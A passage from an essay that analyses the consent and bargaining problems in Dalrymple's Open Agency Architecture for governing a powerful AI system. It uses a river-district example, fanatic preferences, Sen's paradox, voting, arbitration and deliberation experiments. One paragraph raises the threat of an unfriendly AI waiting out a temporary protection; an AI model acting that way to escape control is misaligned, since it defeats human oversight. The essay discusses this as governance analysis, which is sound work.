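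The Pareto baseline still matters just as much for how the districts share the gains. If the upstream district could build its reservoir without any superintelligence, a downstream dictator would have to leave it at least 50 points. The restricted random dictator would then be worth (75, 15.8), and Nash's rule would give (76.9, 17.3), which is slightly worse for the downstream district than bargaining directly from (50, 0).

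Cederborg accepted that the clarified proposal was importantly different but argued that it had a new problem. Some fanatics would find it intolerable for an AI system to let heretics go unpunished. They would be worse off with such a system than with no superintelligence, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. He imagined two such people, Gregg and Jeff, who belong to different faiths and disagree about who is a heretic. Everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them. Any policy that makes anyone's life better therefore makes things worse for Gregg or Jeff, so two people out of eight billion are enough to leave the solver with no Pareto improvements.

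Gregg and Jeff have the same veto as the rejected suitor, no matter how few people agree with them or how much everyone else would gain. But leaving such people off the list of parties could make things worse for others. Cederborg considers a bargain between Bob, who thinks that half of humanity are heretics who deserve punishment, and Dave, an altruist who wants people to have good lives on average. The only policies that both would accept make the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. Nothing in the baseline protects the heretics if they aren't on the list.

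Cederborg returned to the subject in January 2025 in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, where a commenter questioned whether the set of Pareto improvements would be empty.

The commenter first suggested side payments. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic have a button that can produce twenty cakes. The fanatic gains one point for each cake received and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic comes out two points ahead and everyone gains. The commenter added that fanatics and heretics already trade in real life, so perhaps they could do so here too. Cederborg replied that no amount of cake would persuade Bob, who considers a future decided by an unethical AI system worse than one without AI.

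An ordinary utility function is enough for this, although the commenter suspected that it would require an infinite preference. On a scale from 0 to 100, Bob could put the world without AI at 60 and the best possible future under a merciful AI system at 50. No side payment within that future would then persuade him to accept it.

The commenter gave a 20% chance that Bob would change his mind if he knew more and thought longer and, before the two had finished arguing, also gave only a 20% chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements. Cederborg answered that one person keeping such a view is enough to leave none. Bob feels directly that an AI system is unethical if it fails to punish Dave, much as other people feel about a bystander who watches a serious crime and doesn't bother to call the police. His view doesn't rest on mistaken premises that new facts could correct. A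 method that reliably removed this conviction would have to rewrite Bob's morality in ways that would horrify him.

The commenter also suggested milder designs. The AI system could dismantle itself after making the cakes, or build a successor that is unable to punish anyone and so has no duty to. It could also create many human-level systems, none of which decides the fate of the world. Cederborg thought that none of these would fool Bob. Building a successor that can't punish is a way of not punishing, and a system that chooses to create many human-level systems decides the world's fate by making that choice.

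The commenter then agreed that there are no Pareto improvements over "no superintelligence", and proposed a different baseline: a world in which the AI system exists but does nothing. Bob could then no longer object that the system exists, because it exists in the baseline too. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't consider a machine an agent if it never acts. To Bob2, the idle system is harmless, but it becomes unethical when it first acts without punishing anyone. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, and thought the new baseline was an improvement.

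Cederborg is right about the logic. If even two people have preferences like Gregg's and Jeff's, and the solver takes everyone's preferences as given, no shift of the baseline will reliably help. Having many policies to choose from doesn't help either, because one person demands what another refuses. It is harder to say how likely such people are. In survey figures the commenter quoted, over 16% of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. That is surely bravado in many cases, but with eight billion people on the list, the problem arises even if only a tiny fraction mean it.

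If no policy is a Pareto improvement, a strict solver deploys nothing. That is harmless if the result is a quiet world without superintelligence, but disastrous if the result is a race to build it. Dalrymple avoids this deadlock by asking only for policies "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements. Someone must then decide whose losses count when measuring how close a policy is. If Gregg's anguish at seeing heretics prosper counts as much as a heretic's pain, the closest policy may be one that hurts a few heretics to console him.

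### Leaving out hostile preferences

The obvious remedy is to ignore what Gregg wants for heretics. The economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them. A hateful person still belongs to the moral community, but goodwill towards her doesn't require helping her hurt others.

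The commenter suggested two ways to do this in a bargain. One is to strip the parties' preferences of any wish that others suffer before they bargain. The other is to keep such wishes but not let them block a Pareto improvement. If Gregg just enjoyed the sight of burning heretics, the AI system could show him simulated ones. Cederborg replied that Gregg wants real heretics punished, and a convincing film wouldn't satisfy him if he knew it was fake. A fanatic may also want heretics to receive a specific treatment because his scripture prescribes it, not because he wishes them to suffer, and a filter for malice could miss that.

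Some deadlocks don't involve hostility. Cederborg imagines Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of the ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which later fell into ruin. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer temple. Each considers an AI system that does otherwise unethical and worse than no AI system. Neither man wishes anybody harm, and either demand would be easy to meet on its own, but they can't both be met.

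Cederborg's own proposal is to limit which preferences about other people count. A preference about Steve would count only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This would protect heretics from Gregg without anyone having to judge how hateful he is. Cederborg presents giving people this kind of influence over preferences about themselves as necessary for a safe design but far from sufficient, and he admits that there will be many borderline cases. For example, a wish that Steve not drive drunk is about Steve, and he may not approve of it. The upstream district's wish for more water isn't about the downstream district, but it can do that district great harm.

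Amartya Sen's liberal paradox, proved in 1970, shows a further drawback of such protections. In Sen's example, a prude and a more broad-minded man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

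| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| Other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man decides whether he reads the book, the prude will choose that nobody read it rather than read it himself, and the other man will choose to read it rather than have nobody read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man. So each outcome is worse than another by the standard of either personal liberty or Pareto improvement. A solver that always lets people decide their own affairs will sometimes have to reject a policy that everyone prefers.

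Filtering out the men's wishes about each other's reading removes the paradox. The prude would rather not read the book and the other man would like to, so the other man gets it. But both men would have preferred that the prude read it instead, and if they discussed it, they could make that deal. Most people would respect the deal, since each man gave up only what was his to give up. The solver can't impose it on them, because their actual agreement is what makes it acceptable.

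Whoever writes the filter has a lot of power. The delta villagers may object to a plan that gives them a second standpipe and gives the nearby town much more. One official could record their objection as a reasonable complaint about fairness, while another could record it as envy, which is on Harsanyi's list, and delete it. A woman who wants her attacker in prison wants something bad to happen to him, and in a sense everyone who supports criminal law wants the same for offenders. Excluding every preference about other people would avoid these judgements, but it would also delete Dave's altruism and parents' hopes for their children.

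Some filter still seems necessary, because the alternative is to let Gregg and Jeff decide for eight billion people. But the designers then can't defend the chosen policy to Gregg as a good deal, because by his own standards it isn't an improvement and he wouldn't accept it. They can instead tell him, correctly, that his objection doesn't deserve any weight.

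## Approval by vote, and consent to the procedure

Unlike Gregg, most people could reasonably accept a good bargain, and the OAA gives its stakeholders some chances to do so. They vote on the solver's proposal, their governments negotiate the aims, and whatever they approve expires after a set time. These steps add some actual agreement to the calculation, but much less than everyone's consent.

### The review vote

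In Dalrymple's 2022 post, the stakeholders read their reports and then decide by weighted majority vote or by "something that a weighted majority prefers to majority vote".

Suppose the two river districts vote in proportion to population, which gives the upstream district 60% of the votes. Policy A from the first example raises that district from 5 to 9 and lowers the downstream district from 5 to 4, so it passes by 60% to 40%. The downstream district takes part but votes no, and its neighbour can't consent on its behalf. Dalrymple's alternative to majority voting doesn't help, because the same majority has to prefer it. A rule requiring a majority in each district would stop policy A, so the upstream district has no reason to adopt it.

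The vote can also change the bargain. Dalrymple doesn't specify what happens after a no vote. Suppose the solver proposes the shared plan, worth 60 to the upstream district and 30 to the downstream one. If a no vote reopens the weights or the choice of rule, the upstream district can keep voting no until the solver offers the upstream plan, worth 100 to it and 0 to the downstream district. If each district has a veto, neither can do this without risking the whole deal.

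A vote is a useful check on the solver's figures. If policy B is supposed to benefit the farmers at the far end of the canal and 70% of them vote against it, either the figures are wrong or the farmers object to something the figures leave out. Both are good reasons to stop, but nobody will notice unless the count shows how each group voted.

The count should be simple. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced joint statements with help from AI and human experts. Because the AI and the experts could have introduced errors or bias, all the participants then rated their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. The organisers used no AI to compute the results, and anyone with the votes could reproduce them. The OAA could copy this final step, although it would be harder to win approval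 for a dam than for a joint statement.

A report can steer a vote even if every sentence in it is true. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which an official makes a single proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. Suppose most voters want a school budget of $10 million, rejecting the proposal would set it at $4 million, and they dislike overspending as much as underspending. They will then accept anything up to $16 million, and the official could get even more approved if the fallback were worse.

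In the OAA, the report on the status quo describes the fallback. A forecast of catastrophe in that report can both tilt the solver's calculation against the downstream district and make the district vote for the result, so the vote isn't an independent check on the forecast. It would help to let critics write their own report and to show voters the policies the solver didn't choose. Voters could also decide separately whether to deploy any of the safe policies and, if so, which one, so that the district could vote for protection without voting for its neighbour's plan.

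### Agreement between governments

Governments would enter the process before the calculation, while they can still change what the system is for. They would do so through the international agreement on objectives that Dalrymple calls for in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He doesn't think this agreement requires a world government.

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. But a pivotal process affects every country, and Dalrymple's limits on computing power work only if they are effectively global, so a country that refused to sign would still be affected by both. If a country did sign, its people would have consented only to the extent that their government had a mandate to consent for them.

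Objectives are also easier to agree on than policies. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. It compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, with language models judging the results. The method that best matched the agents' views produced fairly general statements. A prompt asking for specifics produced statements that were more useful to policymakers but matched the agents' views less well. Governments might similarly agree to prevent an AI catastrophe but disagree about who should run the system that prevents it.

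### Letting the policy lapse

The shutdown timer lets stakeholders change course periodically, as long as the safety specification keeps most humans "physically and mentally intact". If continuing requires a new vote, the timer favours dissenters, because the policy's supporters have to win again instead of its opponents having to stop it.

With a term of 30 years, someone who is 17 at the first vote can't vote on the policy until she is 47. Dalrymple suggested terms of decades to balance the harm of lock-in against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. But Kolly and Segerie report that he is optimistic about specifications that keep people safe for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Short terms are therefore better for both safety and consent, at least for policies that can achieve something in a short time.

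Many of a policy's effects can't be reversed by ending it. A footnote to Dalrymple's 2022 post mentions an initial period in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", which will still be there when the timer runs out. Kolly and Segerie also describe a way to delete a malfunctioning policy and repeat the earlier steps, but deleting a policy doesn't remove what it has already built, such as a dam.

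People will also have adapted to the policy. Suppose the downstream district originally valued having no deployment at 0. During the first ten years it scraps its old pumps, so a lapse would now leave it at −20. It will then vote to renew a policy worth −10, which it would have rejected at the start. Renewal is therefore weaker evidence of approval than the first vote. The operator could reduce this problem by keeping the old pumps working or by setting aside money to replace them, as mining companies often must do for site restoration.

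A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* pointed out that an unfriendly AI could wait for a temporary protection to end. They asked whether the protective system would instead block any powerful AI system that lacked a cryptographic signature from an approval process set up by human experts. Dalrymple appeared to say yes. If so, the people who hold the signing key may have more control over what replaces the policy than the people who vote to end it.

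### Consent before the result

Jean-Jacques Rousseau observed that majority rule rests on an agreement, and so presupposes unanimity at least once. A person who accepted the rule in advance cannot complain merely because she lost. She consented to a procedure, and that consent can bind her to outcomes she would never have accepted if asked about each one separately.

For example, two companies might sign a contract that sends any dispute to an arbitrator, who later orders one to pay the other $2 million. The loser owes the money because it agreed to arbitration, even though it never agreed to pay that sum and would have refused if asked. In many countries, it owes the money even if the arbitrator made an honest mistake about the facts.

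Prior consent would have the same effect on a computed bargain. If the downstream district had agreed to let the solver decide and accepted the risk of errors, it would have to put up with policy B until the term ends, even if B turned out to be worth 4 to it instead of 6.

Such consent has limits. Under the 1958 New York Convention, which covers foreign arbitration awards, courts can refuse to enforce an award for several reasons, and each of these has a counterpart on the river:

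| Reason to refuse an award | A counterpart on the river |
|---|---|
| The agreement to arbitrate was invalid | The downstream district signed because its neighbour threatened to close the sluice gates |
| A party couldn't present its case | The elicitors never interviewed the farmers at the far end of the canal |
| The award covers matters outside the agreement | The districts agreed to share water, but the policy also moves a village |
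| The parties had agreed on a different panel or procedure | The operator replaced Nash's rule with another after the districts had signed |

The districts would therefore have to settle the list of parties, the weights, the baseline, the bargaining rule and the length of the term before the solver runs. That is a lot to negotiate, but they can do it once instead of for every policy. They should also decide whether they want an AI system to run their water at all. This is the first collective decision in the sequence that Bachmann and colleagues propose for building AI systems, and the answer may be that the best solution doesn't involve technology. The OAA's deployment vote comes at the end, when people have put years of work into the world model and will be reluctant to waste it.

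*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how public consultation changed the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, many Americans objected to the way kidneys were allocated, for example because it might discriminate against the elderly. The process of changing it took 20 years and many rounds of consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the new algorithm, which weighed ten variables. Nobody asks patients to approve each allocation, and many never took part in the consultation, so this isn't unanimous consent to a procedure. But a patient who waits longer under the new algorithm can at least learn how people in her position helped to shape it.

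Agreement to a procedure can also be nearly meaningless. People accept arbitration clauses by clicking on terms they haven't read, and a government could sign up its citizens to a bargaining solver with as little thought. A district that will run out of water without a deal may accept any procedure it is offered. Bob, who thinks a merciful AI system is worse than none, would refuse any procedure that might produce one. Getting everyone to agree beforehand is realistic for two districts, but not for eight billion people.

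Forecasting is also a problem, because districts that can estimate the result of every proposed rule before signing will negotiate the rule much as they would negotiate over the water itself. Agreeing on one rule for many future decisions would help, since it is hard to predict who will gain overall.

### The S-process

People already let software turn their stated values into a decision in the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to recommend grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make, mostly for work on AI risks. Kolly and Segerie's walkthrough includes a roadmap with a stage at which AI companies would formally commit to the OAA. That stage requires, among other things, a fleshed-out bargaining mechanism, "a bit like the S-process".

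The S stands for simulation. Grant evaluators, called recommenders, state how much they value each additional amount of money for each applicant. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose that one recommender can allocate $200,000 in steps of $100,000. She values the first step for a research lab at 10 and the second at 4, and the steps for a policy group at 7 and 5. The software gives one step to each, since 10 and 7 are the highest values. If somebody else has already given the lab $100,000, its next step is worth only 4 to her, so the software gives both of her steps to the policy group. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round, while the funder states how much he values deferring to each of them.

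According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 process, which recommended $34.33 million in grants. The process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. It recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 97% coming from the three recommenders on one track. It also recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed it.

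In a search for Pareto improvements, either of those two could have blocked the grant if it made things worse by their standards. The S-process lets them object but gives them no veto. It works more like letting each participant direct part of a budget than like Nash bargaining. One component, the "synthetic mean recommender", does average everyone's values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was already using it in the round described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), but in 2025 this component accounted for only about a tenth of the money.

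The recommenders have much less reason to refuse than the world's population would. They chose to take part, they broadly share the fund's goals, and none of them owns the money. They rarely suffer if a grant turns out badly. The fund planned another round for 2026, with $10–20 million for its main track, so anyone unhappy with one year's results may get another chance fairly soon. Applicants can also turn down a grant, unlike the delta town, which has no way to refuse a change in the river.

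Above all, the money is Tallinn's own, so he has the right to make the grants whether or not the calculation is a fair compromise. He can adjust the results, and the fund states that funders need not limit themselves to what the process recommends. Nobody owns the world's future, so authority in the OAA would have to come from something other than ownership.

The OAA could easily borrow one feature of the S-process: recommenders revise their values during the process, whereas the OAA's stakeholders vote on a finished proposal. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes a prototype for public decisions with a similar process of revision. Participants rank the options, and state which range they could accept and how important different factors are. The software produces one option within everyone's acceptable range, one compromise, and one new option made by editing the existing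 ones. Participants discuss the results and approve or reject them. If they don't agree, a facilitator changes the options and they state their preferences again.

On the river, the downstream district could answer B by asking for more water in August instead of just voting no. This would also give it more chances to exaggerate, so the districts might limit the number of rounds.

### Whether people accept computed compromises

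The best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the leading statements, which the participants then rank themselves. They criticise the winner, and the system produces revised versions for them to rank.

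*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided afterwards. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. This is good evidence that predicted preferences can help find a compromise that people like.

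It is weaker evidence that participants would accept a policy chosen this way. People in a 15-minute exercise can endorse a statement about the voting age without giving anything up, but a district that accepts policy B might have to give up some of its water. The machine also gave minority views more than proportional weight after participants had criticised the first statement. That may be desirable, but it isn't a neutral summary of what the group wants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's (2025) objection that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. People can deliberate well and still disagree, and software that searches for agreement may hide their disagreement.

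Liking the result is also different from accepting the method. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which 1,850 Germans considered the use of AI for various tasks in deliberation. They were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those who were sceptical of AI. They didn't see any output, and good results might have changed their minds, but people who refuse to take part won't see those results.

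Older experiments suggest that people respond to having a say as well as to the decision itself. In 2010 Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman published an experiment in which groups could introduce a penalty for uncooperative behaviour. Sometimes the group's vote decided, and sometimes a computer ignored the vote and decided at random. The penalty increased cooperation more when the group had voted for it than when the computer had imposed it, even after accounting for differences between people who vote for penalties and those who don't. This suggests that the downstream district might comply more willingly with the same policy, B, if the district had voted for it.

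But people can value having a say even when it has no effect. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target in a 1990 experiment. Students who could comment before the researchers set the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, too late to change it, still thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment at all. A designer could therefore make people feel better about a policy by consulting them and ignoring what they said, and their high satisfaction wouldn't show that they had consented.

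Interviews in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) suggest what the losing side wants. One version of the process let participants see how others had voted, and this did the most to make the decision seem legitimate to them. Participants also asked for explanations of why a proposal had failed and for a chance to vote again. One admitted to trusting the process when a proposal passed and doubting it when one failed. The OAA could provide the explanations and voting records with fairly little effort, but a new vote takes more effort once construction has started.

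AI delegates could make participation easier, but they could also make it less real. On Low and colleagues' platform, an agent interviews its user, joins deliberations when she is absent, and lets her correct anything it has written for her. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them. Opinions that agents wrote from stored information resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues warn that delegates could distort decisions while "creating the appearance of broad participation".

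Even among humans, the measured level of agreement depends on how one counts people who stay silent. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) calculates that all members agreed in 24 of 100 human groups by the dataset's usual method, but in 57 if one leaves out people who never posted a message. A similar choice could decide the OAA's vote. If 45% of people vote for B, 30% vote against it and 25% don't vote, B has 60% of the votes cast but the support of less than half the population. People who don't vote haven't agreed to anything, and a rule that ignores them needs its own justification.

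### How binding the public's say is

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. It resembles the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Applied to the OAA, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What it could mean in the OAA |
|---|---|---|
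| 0 | None | The founding coalition decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The coalition consults the public and interprets the answers |
| 2 | Specifies a decision, which the authority can amend or veto under set rules | A public vote decides unless the coalition overrules it on stated grounds |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | A public no stops the deployment |
| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | Each lapse of the policy triggers a new binding vote |
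| 5 | Also governs when and how to use such processes | The public can change the weights, the bargaining rule and the voting system |

The 2022 design could be at almost any of the first five levels, depending on who the stakeholders are. If only governments and AI companies vote, everyone else is at level 0, however binding the vote is. If the public votes and the coalition has to obey, the design reaches level 3, and the shutdown timer could take it to level 4. It wouldn't reach level 5 if the coalition chose the list, the weights and the solver's rule.

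For comparison, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI system. The company used the results to train a research model, and used one of the principles to train a model it deployed. This is probably level 1, since the public's input informed the company's decisions but didn't bind it.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can commit people to a bad decision if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate. They also want outsiders to be able to understand how the process reached its decision. This would be difficult in the OAA, since few voters could follow the world model or the proofs. It might be wise to begin with a binding vote on a small water scheme, where people can compare the forecasts with what happens, before holding one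 on a policy for the whole planet.

### Three possible designs

The first design deploys whatever the solver selects. The second adds the review vote, as Dalrymple's 2022 post does. The third begins with an agreement on the procedure, then runs the solver and ends with a vote.

| | Bargain only | Bargain, then vote | Agreed procedure, bargain, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have agreed to | Nothing | The policy, if they voted for it | The procedure, and also the policy if they voted for it |
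| What one can tell a district that objects | "The policy is good for you" | "You had a vote, but you lost" | "You accepted the rules that led to this" |
| If the solver makes an honest mistake | The case for the policy fails | Those who voted yes may have accepted the risk | Everyone who signed has accepted the risk, within agreed limits |
| Main weakness | Nobody can refuse | A majority can overrule the rest | Negotiations are slow, and some parties may never sign |

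The second design is better than the first because it can catch errors and some people actually approve the policy. But it offers the outvoted district little more than the first does. The third gives that district a reason to accept a result it dislikes, as long as it was free to refuse the procedure.

In the third design, the final vote can undo the first agreement. Suppose both districts agree to use Nash's rule, which selects the shared plan. If either district can then vote no for any reason, the upstream district can refuse and demand the upstream plan. But if neither can vote no, both must rely entirely on a world model they don't fully understand. Courts review arbitration awards on limited grounds, and the districts could review policies the same way. A majority in either district could send a policy back if the operator broke the agreed rules, the forecasts contain a serious error,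 or the policy covers something outside the agreement, but not just because it wants a larger share.

The districts would also need to agree on a court or panel, independent of the operator, to judge whether an objection met these conditions. They could still let either district leave at the end of a term for any reason, after giving notice and paying its share of the cost of restoring the old supply.

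None of this is quick, and Dalrymple designed the OAA for a period when there may be very little time. The second design might be the best available for a policy that only prevents a catastrophe, provided that the policy's term really is short. The division of the water can be decided later by a slower procedure, as long as the coalition keeps it out of that policy.
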